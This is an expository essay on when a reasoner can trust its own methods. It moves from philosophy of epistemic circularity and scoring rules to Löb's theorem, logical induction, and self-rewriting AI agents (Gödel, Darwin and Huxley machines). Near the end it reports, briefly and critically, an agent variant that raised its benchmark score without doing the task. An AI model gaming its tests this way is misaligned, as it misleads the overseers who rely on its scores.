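If some circular reasoning is unavoidable, we need a way to tell the harmless kind from Roxanne's. The philosopher Michael Bergmann proposed that circularity is harmful when a person doubts the source, or ought to, and harmless otherwise. He imagines a juror who isn't sure that a witness named Hank is trustworthy. That juror is convinced when another juror mentions having overheard Hank say he is trustworthy. This reasoning is plainly bad, and Bergmann's explanation is that someone who doubts Hank shouldn't rely on Hank's word to remove the doubt.

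Bergmann's proposal explains why a person who ordinarily trusts her memory may use it to judge how reliable her memory is. It explains Roxanne's mistake less well. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she doesn't doubt her gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she can't find out by reading it. Bergmann could reply that a driver ought to question a gauge she knows nothing about. But then we need to know when people ought to doubt a source, which is most of what we hoped the distinction would tell us.

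*Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante, 2011) contains a further objection from Patrick Bondy and a reply by Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander. Bondy changes the example so that the first juror is a trusting man who has no doubts about Hank and no reason to have any. The juror idly wonders what reasons there are for trusting Hank, then hears Hank call himself reliable. Bondy says this still gives the juror no reason to trust him. He also finds it odd that a skeptic could gain justified beliefs just by worrying less.

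Delaplante and Alexander reply that our intuitions about Hank are less settled than this. If a stranger gives you directions but warns you he is bad at them, you will trust the directions less. To be consistent, you should perhaps trust them slightly more if he says he is good at directions.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose everyone who knows the way to the courthouse claims to know it, but so do 80 percent of those who don't. A stranger's claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise your confidence that he knows the way from 50 to about 56 percent. The claim is some evidence, though weak, because some people who don't know the way would admit it. If all of them claimed to know it, the claim would be no evidence at all.

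This suggests that a better test than Bergmann's is whether the source's own output could have shown it to be unreliable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to trust a witness only because he says he is reliable, but that people can reasonably use a rich body of his testimony to judge him. Hours of testimony give a witness many chances to contradict himself, which the single statement "I am reliable" does not.

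But a source can reveal some faults more easily than others. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what would happen if our vision made random mistakes. We would see a chair in one place and then in another, and soon notice something was wrong. If our vision made the same mistake every time, its reports would be consistent and we might never find out.

Ana can check her own judgment by forecasting the same application twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answer. If she says 6 percent one time and 34 percent the next, she has found a fault without outside help. But if the true chance is 20 percent and she says 40 percent both times, her answers will agree even though both are too high. Repeating a forecast can reveal noise, but to detect bias she needs to know what happened to the restaurants.

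The test can't defend our basic sources against a determined skeptic. Bondy supports a similar principle with the example of someone with a cold who sniffs the milk. The milk would smell fine to him even if it were sour, so his sniff gives him no reason to drink it. Delaplante and Alexander object that our experience would be the same if a demon were systematically deceiving us. On Bondy's principle, we would have no reason to believe that no demon is doing so. This is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it needn't stop Ana from checking a forecasting method, because a demon who deceived her about everything would affect her old method as much as her new one.

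### Why present beliefs always expect to win

A reasoner could also ask which method will be most accurate, and adopt that one. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compares this to buying a consumer magazine that ranks consumer magazines. Each magazine might give a different ranking, so the rankings can't help you until you have decided which magazine to trust.

Lewis calls a method immodest if someone who used it to estimate the accuracy of every available method would rank none above it. He considers immodesty necessary for a method to deserve stable trust, because anyone who trusts a method without it should accept the resulting estimates and switch to a rival. He doesn't consider it sufficient, because even a bad method can easily be immodest. In an example he borrows, a fortune-teller looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable,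 and saw the answer "Yes."

The Brier score is a numerical example. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)², as in the earlier example of Ana's erratic loan forecasts. Someone who believes that p is 0.7 can make the second term zero only by saying 0.7, so she expects any other forecast to score worse.

| Chance of the event | Expected score for saying 70% | Expected score for saying 90% |
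|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Lower scores are better. Someone who believes 70 percent will use the first row and expect to beat a rival who says 90 percent by 0.08. The rival will use the second row and expect to win by the same margin. Both calculations are correct, so only outcomes can show which of them is right. If such events happen 90 percent of the time, about 70 outcomes would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the earlier formula for paired forecasts.

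Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people always expect their best score from stating what they believe. If the score added up the errors without squaring them, it would not be proper, because someone who believed 70 percent would expect a total error of 0.84 from saying so and only 0.60 from saying 100 percent. A proper rule removes this reason to exaggerate, which makes it a good way to score forecasts. But it also means that people can't use their own expected scores to check whether their beliefs are accurate.

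Lewis at first seemed to have found that immodesty could do more. He studied a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for estimating how common something is from a sample. Each method adds λ imaginary cases to the real ones, divided equally among the possible kinds. If Ana has seen one restaurant and it closed, the method with λ = 2 adds one imaginary closure and one imaginary survival. It puts the chance that the next restaurant will close at

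(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

A larger λ makes the method more cautious. With λ = 0, Ana would be certain, after seeing a single closure, that the next restaurant will close too.

Lewis proved that, under a measure of accuracy Carnap had used, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence. That would have settled which one to use, but when every case in the sample is of the same kind, or the sample is empty, the immodest method is λ = 0. Lewis considered this method plainly unreasonable and suspected the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman then proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis, 1974) reports that, with this change, every method in the family, rash or cautious, is immodest on any evidence, so immodesty can't be used to choose between them.

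Ana's current beliefs can still give her reason to learn more and change her opinion. Suppose she thinks the closure rate is equally likely to be 5 or 25 percent. Her best forecast is 15 percent, with an expected score of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.255. If she looks up the rate in the table and uses it, she expects a score of 0.095 if the rate is 5 percent and 0.375 if it is 25, for an average of 0.235. Her current beliefs therefore give her reason to use a method that will probably lead her to a different forecast. That reason depends on her trust in the table, which is itself one of her current beliefs.

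### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

A machine could try to avoid all this by changing its methods only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes such a design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms, or statements accepted without proof, about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a numerical measure of future success, called utility, which takes into account the computing time used.

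The search produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine's software and an attempted proof about it. The machine runs the rewriting program only after it has proved that

utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the software as it is

The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not miss a larger improvement by adopting the first small one it finds. If it leaves its software as it is, it will keep searching, so the value of leaving it alone already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore shows that it is better than waiting. He calls this result the global optimality theorem.

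The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof from false axioms can reach a false conclusion. If the machine's axioms included the television advertisement's claim that 90 percent of restaurants fail in their first year, it could correctly derive that it should forecast like Ana at her worst.

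Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and adds that in such cases "humans cannot do much either." This is too pessimistic. Researchers have evidence, though not proof, that a semester of practice reduces errors about sunk costs, and some designers of self-revising systems have replaced the proof with tests.

### Why a system can't certify an equal

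The machine has a further difficulty when it wants to replace itself with something that also relies on proofs. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P." It seems harmless for T to assert □P → P, which means "if T can prove P, then P is true." Löb showed that

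if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

In words, T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement. One explanation starts from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves that if T can prove P, then P is true.
2. T then also proves that if P is false, T can't prove P.
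3. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom, and call the result T*. It follows from step 2 that T* proves that T can't prove P.
4. T fails to prove P exactly when "P is false" can be added without a contradiction. T* has therefore proved that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, T* must then be inconsistent.
6. If T together with "P is false" leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

Now suppose a machine that reasons with T is designing a faster successor that also reasons with T. The successor will take an action only after proving it safe.

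1. The machine can't check each of the successor's future actions, because it is building the successor to find plans that it can't find itself.
2. It therefore needs a general guarantee. For every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. One possible action is to erase all the bank's loan records. For this action, the guarantee is "if T proves that erasing the records is safe, then it is safe."
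4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that sentence only if T can prove that erasing the records is safe.
5. T had better not be able to prove that. So T can't prove the guarantee for this action, and therefore can't prove it for all actions.

The successor may be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, but the machine can't prove this in general using the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying systems in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treated it as part of the broader question of how a system can have justified confidence in a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems that limit the length of proofs, so such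 a limit doesn't help by itself.

A system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. For example, a system T₁ could consist of a system T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true. T₂ would be T₁ plus the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. Each replacement loses one of the added axioms, so a machine that is supposed to keep improving would have to keep giving up some of its power to reason. After ten replacements, none of the added axioms would be left.

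The obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. If the new software would make the same decisions in less time, the machine can prove that the two versions act alike without trusting the proofs behind those decisions. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine. But he says that a proof in favor of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. Löb's theorem suggests that such proofs will be hard to find when the later rewrites depend on proofs that nobody has seen yet.

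A proof of a system's own soundness wouldn't be reassuring anyway. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only inconsistent systems of this kind can prove their own consistency. Such a proof would be worse than Roxanne's flawless record, because it would show that the system was inconsistent.

### Trusting later beliefs without a proof

People trust arithmetic without having proved that it is consistent, so perhaps a machine could trust its successors in a similar way. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm called a logical inductor that does something like this. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted, and revises them as it receives more proofs.

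Logical induction treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in a way that such a trader could spot, the trader could make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually stop being wrong in that way.

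Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability it gives to a statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Leaving out some technical details, the result is

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows." If the inductor learned only that it will later consider a statement more than 70 percent likely, it would already consider the statement about 70 percent likely or more.

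To see why, suppose its price today on that condition were only 50 cents. A trader could buy a share for 50 cents, then get a refund if the later price is not above 70 cents, or sell for a profit of at least 20 cents if it is. The trader can't lose, so if such chances kept coming up, he would make unlimited profits, which the definition rules out. The exact theorem uses a blurred cutoff because a statement can refer to its own future price. With a sharp cutoff, "The price of this statement will be below 50 cents" would create a paradox like "this sentence is false."

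The inductor also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length, even an enormous length, will derive a contradiction from its axioms. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because a high probability isn't a proof. The inductor is more like a forecaster who learns the outcomes than like Roxanne, because new proofs keep showing which of its earlier probabilities were wrong.

However, this trust requires that the proofs the inductor sees come from consistent axioms. The guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Most importantly, the later reasoner is the same algorithm after more computation, so the theorem doesn't apply to a successor with a different design or different goals. The theorem also covers only beliefs, but a system that builds successors has to decide what to do.

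In 2021, the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues defined a condition for deferring to another reasoner, who could be one's own later self. They called it total trust. Ana totally trusts another reasoner if, for any quantity X and any number t, her estimate of X would be at least t if she learned only that the other reasoner's estimate is at least t. Dorst and colleagues proved that Ana meets this condition exactly when she expects to do at least as well, in every possible decision, by following the other reasoner's beliefs as by following her own.

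If Ana plans to look up the closure rate in a good table, she can reasonably have this kind of trust in her later judgment, because she will know everything she knows now plus the closure rate. A course is different if it also changes what she finds convincing. If the teacher took his figures from the television advertisement, she might finish the course sure that nine restaurants in ten will fail. Expecting to be sure of this later gives her no reason to believe it now, unless she has reason to think the course makes people right as well as sure.

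## What can justify adopting a new method without proof?

When Ana finishes her course in base rates, she will have no proof that her new method is better, but she will still have to decide whether to use it on Monday's applications. Philosophers disagree about what could justify her in adopting it. Some look at how well the method fits her other judgments, some look at its record, and others ask how far she should trust herself.

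### Adjusting rules and judgments until they agree

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify a rule of reasoning by testing it against the particular inferences we already accept. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, quote his conclusion that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either." John Rawls later named this state of agreement reflective equilibrium.

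Ana might begin with the rule that every new restaurant has a 17 percent chance of closing within a year. Then she meets an applicant who already runs three profitable restaurants. She is sure that 17 percent is too high for him, so she amends the rule to allow for an applicant's record. The next applicant has no record but is charming, and Ana feels that he is likely to succeed. She can't think why charming a loan officer would help keep a restaurant open, so she keeps the rule and overrides the feeling. One point in favor of Goodman's account is that it is hard to see where else she could start. Anyone who criticizes her rules has to appeal to other rules or judgments that somebody already accepts.

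But a colleague could settle the second case the other way. He amends the rule to "start from the base rate unless the applicant makes an excellent impression." The rule now fits all his judgments, so he has reached equilibrium too, yet if impressions predict nothing, his forecasts will be worse than Ana's.

In 1980, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected that people can endorse a fallacy even after thinking it over. They pointed to a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the gambler's fallacy as a rule about dice. Its author had considered both the rule and the cases and saw no conflict. Stich and Nisbett proposed relying instead on the considered judgments of the people we regard as experts.

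The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 that theories of good reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions, which theorists only put in order. He compared reasoning to grammar. Native speakers lose track of long sentences, but their sense of what is grammatical still determines the grammar of their language. On this view, a gambler who thinks a six is due has made a slip he could correct by his own standards, since he probably also believes that earlier rolls don't affect the next one.

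The critical thinking class gives Cohen some support, because students accepted the rules in easy cases and then used those cases to correct themselves in harder ones. But a stubborn gambler could instead reject the rule and decide that past rolls of the dice do affect the next one, and Cohen's account doesn't explain why the judgment in the easy case should take priority.

Relying on experts doesn't solve the problem either, unless we know which ones to trust. Whoever wrote the logic textbook was presumably an expert by the standards of his day, and most of the researchers whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned trusted small samples too much. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a long dispute between researchers who are skeptical of expert judgment and others who admire it. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who came from opposite sides, agreed in 2009 that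 an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Ana would therefore have to ask about an expert's record before deferring to him.

Bishop and Trout complain more broadly that philosophers who test theories against considered judgments make it almost impossible to learn that those judgments are badly wrong. Physicists who worked this way would have rejected relativity, because it contradicts what people believe about whether two events happen at the same time. Chemists can reasonably be conservative about the periodic table because they have overwhelming evidence for it, whereas alchemists had no such evidence for their views, so their conservatism only prolonged their ignorance.

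Defenders of equilibrium reply that people should also make their judgments consistent with the best available theories, including those of psychology. Ana's colleague would then have to reconcile his trust in impressions with research showing that interviews are poor predictors. This answers the complaint, but most of the justification now comes from the research.

### Choosing the method with the best record

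Bishop and Trout give priority to the research in their account, strategic reliabilism. They recommend methods that are accurate across a wide range of problems, weighing that accuracy against the time and effort the methods take. They also recommend putting the most effort into the problems that matter most. Bishop later tested one way of teaching such methods in a critical thinking class.

Bishop and Trout's main evidence comes from comparisons of experts with simple formulas. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reported on twenty experiments in which simple prediction rules were more reliable than experts. A later formula that used criminal and prison records predicted who would reoffend better than criminologists did. In another study, clinical psychologists saw a formula's diagnosis before making their own, and were still less accurate than the formula. Bishop and Trout conclude that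 when both have the same evidence, formulas are at least as reliable as experts and usually more so. Ahlstrom-Vij (2019), in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, mentions a case closer to Ana's work, in which formulas predicted credit risks better than bank officers did.

To illustrate how Ana's bank could apply the account, suppose it has tested three methods that all turn away the same number of good applicants. The numbers are invented.

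| Method | Hours per application | Bad loans approved per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| A formula that starts from the base rate | 0.5 | 8 |
| The formula, then an interview after which the officer may overrule it | 2.5 | 9 |
| The formula, then a close study of the accounts | 5.5 | 6 |

The bank can rule out the interview because it takes longer than the formula alone and produces worse decisions. Studying the accounts takes an extra 500 hours per hundred applications. If an hour costs $60, the bank pays $30,000 to avoid two bad loans, so the study is worth doing only if a bad loan loses more than $15,000 on average. For small equipment loans that lose $6,000 when they fail, the bank should use the formula alone. For loans that lose $80,000, it should study the accounts, unless its officers could prevent larger losses by spending those hours on something else.

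The bank also has to ask where these figures came from. If it tested the methods only on restaurants, and only while the economy was growing, it has little evidence about bakeries or recessions. A new method has no record, so the bank would have to start from the record of similar methods, as Ana did when she used the average effect of bias training as her base rate.

A follower of Goodman might object that Bishop and Trout rely on considered judgments too, since they must have judged that accuracy, effort and importance are what matter. Bishop and Trout could grant this and keep most of their view. They claim only that considered judgments shouldn't be the final test of a theory, so people can still use them. Ana can use her judgment to decide that she wants accurate forecasts, then choose a method by checking which one's forecasts turn out to be accurate.

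### Reading your own judgment like a gauge

Ana can apply the same thinking to herself. In 2009, the philosopher Roger White examined the idea of treating oneself and other people as thermometers. When Ana looks over a proposal and feels that the restaurant will close, she can treat this feeling as a reading and ask how often such readings are right. If p is the chance of closure before the reading, and she is right with probability r whether a restaurant is going to close or survive, the chance of closure afterward is

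pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

With a base rate of 17 percent and an r of 0.7, the chance that the restaurant will fail is 0.119 / 0.368, or about 32 percent. She should therefore expect it to survive, even though her feelings are right 70 percent of the time. If her feelings are right only half the time, r is 0.5 and the formula gives the base rate of 17 percent, so she should ignore the feeling.

The philosopher David Christensen has argued that evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs even if we have reasoned perfectly. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) discusses a cargo pilot whose employer asks her mid-flight to go to Los Angeles instead of Philadelphia. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has enough fuel. She then studies her dials, which she knows will strongly support one answer or the other, and becomes confident that she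 has enough. Ground control now tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that leaves pilots feeling normal but no better than chance at interpreting such dials. Many philosophers think she should go back to 50 percent, even if the warning is mistaken and she interpreted the dials correctly.

This is harder to justify than it seems. Before takeoff, the pilot would have agreed that the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel a given set of readings indicates. By the usual rules for updating probabilities, she should therefore stay confident in her conclusion about the dials. The thermometer comparison seems to solve this problem. If she treats her conclusion as an instrument reading, the warning cancels that reading and she returns to the level of confidence she had before it.

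Schoenfield shows that this solution breaks down if the reading is supposed to tell the pilot what her evidence supports.

1. The warning can return her to 50 percent only if she began evenly undecided about whether the dials support "enough fuel" or "too little."
2. If she is evenly undecided about that, then the dials by themselves should leave her 50 percent confident that she has enough fuel.
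3. In that case, the dials by themselves support neither answer.
4. The pilot can work this out too. She would then know that her conclusion, "the dials support enough fuel," is false, so she couldn't use it as a reading.

Schoenfield's own proposal distinguishes a person's quick opinions from her considered ones. If the pilot had only five seconds, she would say she has no idea what the dials mean, but with more time she would reach a definite view about the fuel. She can treat that considered view as expert testimony until she learns that she has hypoxia. On this account, she is uncertain about the fuel and about what she would conclude, but not about what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people like her do and doesn't claim that it fits an ideal reasoner. The considered opinions in her model still break the usual rules for updating.

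Ana's readings are about restaurants, so she can avoid the contradiction and estimate r from her records. But once the course has changed how she judges proposals, she can no longer use her old record to tell how reliable she is. Until she has a new record, her best evidence is from trials of people who took similar courses.

### Knowing a good rule and ignoring it

Ahlstrom-Vij argued in 2013 that people can't rely on themselves to improve their reasoning. *A Case for Epistemic Agency* (Olson 2015) summarizes two of his reasons. The first is that people seldom notice their own biases, so they lack the motivation to correct them. The second is that even someone who wants to correct a bias has to recognize each time it affects her, leave her other judgments alone, and adjust by the right amount. For example, someone who learns that she is too kind to charming applicants may become too harsh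 with them.

Olson disagrees, and regards forming beliefs as a skill people can develop. Similarly, we can't make our hearts beat 72 times a minute by deciding to, but we can lower our resting heart rate by jogging. The training trials partly support both philosophers. Students in the critical thinking class improved, but they had a teacher who spent a semester pointing out their mistakes.

People have trouble following a good rule even when someone gives them one. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested people's knowledge of baseball and then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. According to Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, people saw each player's statistics and his team's final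 position. The researchers told them that they would get about 75 percent right by always choosing the player from the highest-placed team. People who knew more about baseball relied on this rule less and did worse, but were more confident.

In another experiment, Arkes and colleagues asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honors. They provided a formula that was right 70 percent of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66 percent right. Participants who could earn ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. The difference is small, but both groups would have done better by always following the formula.

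People who know a lot about baseball differ from others in many ways, so the baseball experiment can't establish that overconfidence made them ignore the rule. Sieck and Arkes tested this more directly. In their first experiment, 114 students played lawyers predicting whether real survey respondents thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her life. Some could consult an equation that was right about 74 percent of the time on new cases. These students consulted it in fewer than half of the cases and got 65 percent right, slightly more than students without it. When their answers differed from the equation's, they were right only about a quarter of the time and the equation was right the rest, but afterward they estimated that they had been right in about half of these cases or more.

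Telling students after each case whether they were right didn't reduce their overconfidence. In a third experiment, students got more thorough feedback, with graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy and questions to check that they understood them. They became less overconfident, used the equation more and made better judgments. This is good evidence that overconfidence is one reason people neglect useful rules.

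Professionals neglect them too. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that helped emergency doctors recognize heart disease. Once the researchers stopped requiring its use, the doctors applied it to only 2.8 percent of patients.

Based on such findings, Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that most people should treat certain reliable rules as basic principles that need no further reason. An "enlightened few" would choose the rules for their reliability and keep that reason to themselves. Meehl had pointed out that a formula for predicting whether someone will go to the movies this week should be set aside if we learn that he has broken his leg. But people think they have found such exceptions too often, so those who follow a rule only because it is reliable will drop it when they should keep it.

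Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that teaching people about overconfidence would make them stick to the rules. He argues that people who know a rule is reliable still believe they can beat it, and that the kind of feedback that worked in the laboratory is rarely practical elsewhere. This is fair, but he also assumes that the few will be less overconfident because they know more. The baseball experiment suggests the opposite, at least for knowledge of the subject. Secrecy also makes it harder to find out when a rule has started to fail. Loan officers are the people most likely to notice, but if they don't know that the rule depends on its record, they have no reason to report the failure.

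A bank could get much of the benefit openly. It could require officers to use the formula, let them overrule it only for reasons they write down, and count how often their overrides turn out to be right. *On Epistemic Agency* (Ahlstrom 2010) argues for requirements of this sort on the grounds that people are biased and overconfident. Ana might resent the requirement, but she would learn whether her exceptions to the formula were justified.

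### Reasoning with other people

Ana could also talk through her applications with colleagues. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012 that reflecting on our beliefs improves them much less than philosophers have assumed, partly because we often don't know why we hold them. In one experiment he cites, shoppers chose the stockings at the right end of a display four times as often as those at the left end. They said they had chosen for the knit or the workmanship, and never mentioned the position.

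Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that people can reflect without knowing the causes of their beliefs. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing what made him suspicious of the defendant. Ambardekar accepts that reflection is valuable only if it changes people's minds for the better, and supposes for the sake of argument that solitary reflection doesn't. But he argues that Kornblith hasn't shown that reflection also fails to do this when people exchange reasons and objections with others.

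This defense addresses one argument, and Ambardekar doesn't claim to show that reasoning together is reliable overall. The evidence on that is mixed. People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which should make colleagues useful critics, but Kahneman's textbook team discussed a discouraging base rate and carried on anyway.

Ana will learn more from colleagues if they reach their own conclusions before they talk. Suppose that she and a colleague each have an r of 0.7, make their errors independently, and both predict that a restaurant will close. Each prediction multiplies the odds of closure, initially 17/83, by 0.7/0.3, so together they bring the chance to about 53 percent. If the colleague agreed only after hearing her opinion, he may have added nothing, and the chance could still be 32 percent.

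### How much evidence is enough

None of these accounts tells Ana's bank how sure it must be before it adopts a new method. That depends on what the bank could gain and lose. Let G be the gain if the method is better than the old one, L the loss if it is worse, and C the cost of switching. If p is the probability that the method is better, the bank should expect to profit from switching when pG is greater than (1 − p)L + C, which means

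p > (L + C) / (G + L)

Suppose a better method would earn the bank an extra $100,000 a year for five years, a worse one would lose it $100,000 a year, and switching costs $20,000. The table shows how sure the bank would have to be in three situations.

| If the method is worse | Gain if better (G) | Loss if worse (L) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank notices and switches back after one year | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
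| The bank is stuck with it for five years | $500,000 | $500,000 | 52% |
| The bank suffers a disaster | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | 91% |

In the earlier example, Ana began with 30 percent confidence that a course would help. A colleague's praise raised this to 36 percent, and a positive trial raised it to 87 percent. If the bank can switch back after a year, 30 percent is enough to justify adopting the course. If it can't, the colleague's praise is not enough, but the trial is. If failure could bring disaster, even the trial is not enough, and the bank should wait for a second, independent trial. A positive result there would raise its confidence to about 99 percent. The bank needs more confidence when the stakes are higher because being wrong would do more harm, even though the method is just as likely to work.

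A higher switching cost also raises the confidence needed. If the switch cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, the bank that can switch back would need 50 percent confidence instead of 20 percent.

Even a bank with enough confidence to switch might do better to run a trial first. With no trial, the bank that can switch back should expect to gain $60,000 (0.3 × $480,000 − 0.7 × $120,000). If it switches only after a positive trial, it should expect to gain about $111,000, because it will usually avoid methods that don't work. The trial is therefore worth about $51,000, minus whatever the bank loses by waiting for the result. For the bank that would be stuck for five years, a trial is worth about $97,000, since without one it shouldn't switch at all.

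The first row of the table assumes that the bank would notice a bad method within a year. That is realistic if the method is disastrous, but Ana's bank would need about 10,000 forecasts to detect a 10 percent change in its officers' scores. Being able to return to the old method helps little if the bank can't tell whether the new one is worse.

Some changes are also hard to undo, even after people see them fail. The bank can withdraw a new loan form in an afternoon, but it can't make fifty officers unlearn what a course taught them. The programmers in METR's study became reluctant to work without AI, even though they only had to switch off a tool. The bank should therefore ask for stronger evidence before retraining its officers than before changing a form, even if it expects the same gain from both.

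## When is an AI system warranted in revising its own methods?

Suppose Ana's bank gives part of her job to an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task step by step using tools, such as a search of old loan files. The agent reads each application and forecasts whether the restaurant will close. Its method depends partly on the language model and partly on the code around it, which contains its instructions and tools. An agent that can write code can also rewrite its own, so somebody has to decide which rewrites to keep.

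Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would keep only those changes to its own code that it had proved useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider this impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests should help an agent that writes code, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore replaced the proof with a trial, in which the agent makes the change and then takes a test. A trial can't provide certainty, and it has the same problems that psychologists have had with testing people.

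### An agent that edits its own code

Zhang and colleagues' system searches for better agents in a loop:

1. It starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
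3. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the best agents went on to another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

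After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software projects, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so these gains came from changes to the tools and procedures around it, such as a more precise editing tool and trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

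Part of the gain on Polyglot was luck. During the search, the best agent solved 38.0 percent of the tasks it tried. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full set, it solved 30.7 percent, while the first agent scored about 14 percent both times. The improvement shrank from 24 points to 16.5 because of regression to the mean. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score by six or seven points either way, and an agent that comes first among dozens has probably had some good luck. The 50.0 percent on SWE-bench comes from tasks used in the search, so it may also be somewhat too high.

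Zhang and colleagues also report a variant that raised its score without doing the task. A system that searches for high scores will find such shortcuts if they exist.

### When a good score is a poor guide

The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded those ancestors and never found the agent.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's score predicts the performance of its descendants. For finished searches, they compared the figure that guided each search with the best score among an agent's descendants. For the Darwin machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. An agent may solve many tasks and still be bad at improving its own code, or its design may leave little room for improvement.

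Their own system judges an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants, combined, have passed. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 60 of 180, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 99 of 180. A's own score is higher, at 50 percent against 40. But A and its descendants have passed 90 of 240 tests, or 38 percent, while B and its descendants have passed 123, or 51 percent, so the system gives B priority when choosing which agent to build on. The correlations for this measure were 0.778 and 0.626. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests, and without that weighting the measure's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller (0.512 against 0.406).

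The better guide led to only slightly better agents. After 800 test runs each, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7 percent) and the Darwin machine's solved 32 (53.3 percent). The two-task difference could easily be luck, but the Huxley machine did use less than half the computing time. A larger experiment is more convincing. Wang and colleagues let the Huxley machine improve an agent on 500 tasks, then tested it on 207 tasks not used in the search. The improved agent solved 40.1 percent of these, while the original agent solved 34.8 percent.

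The theory assumes that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions are realistic for coding exercises, since the computer can reset the project after each attempt. They are less realistic for an agent that approves loans, because the bank can't take back a loan that an early version approved.

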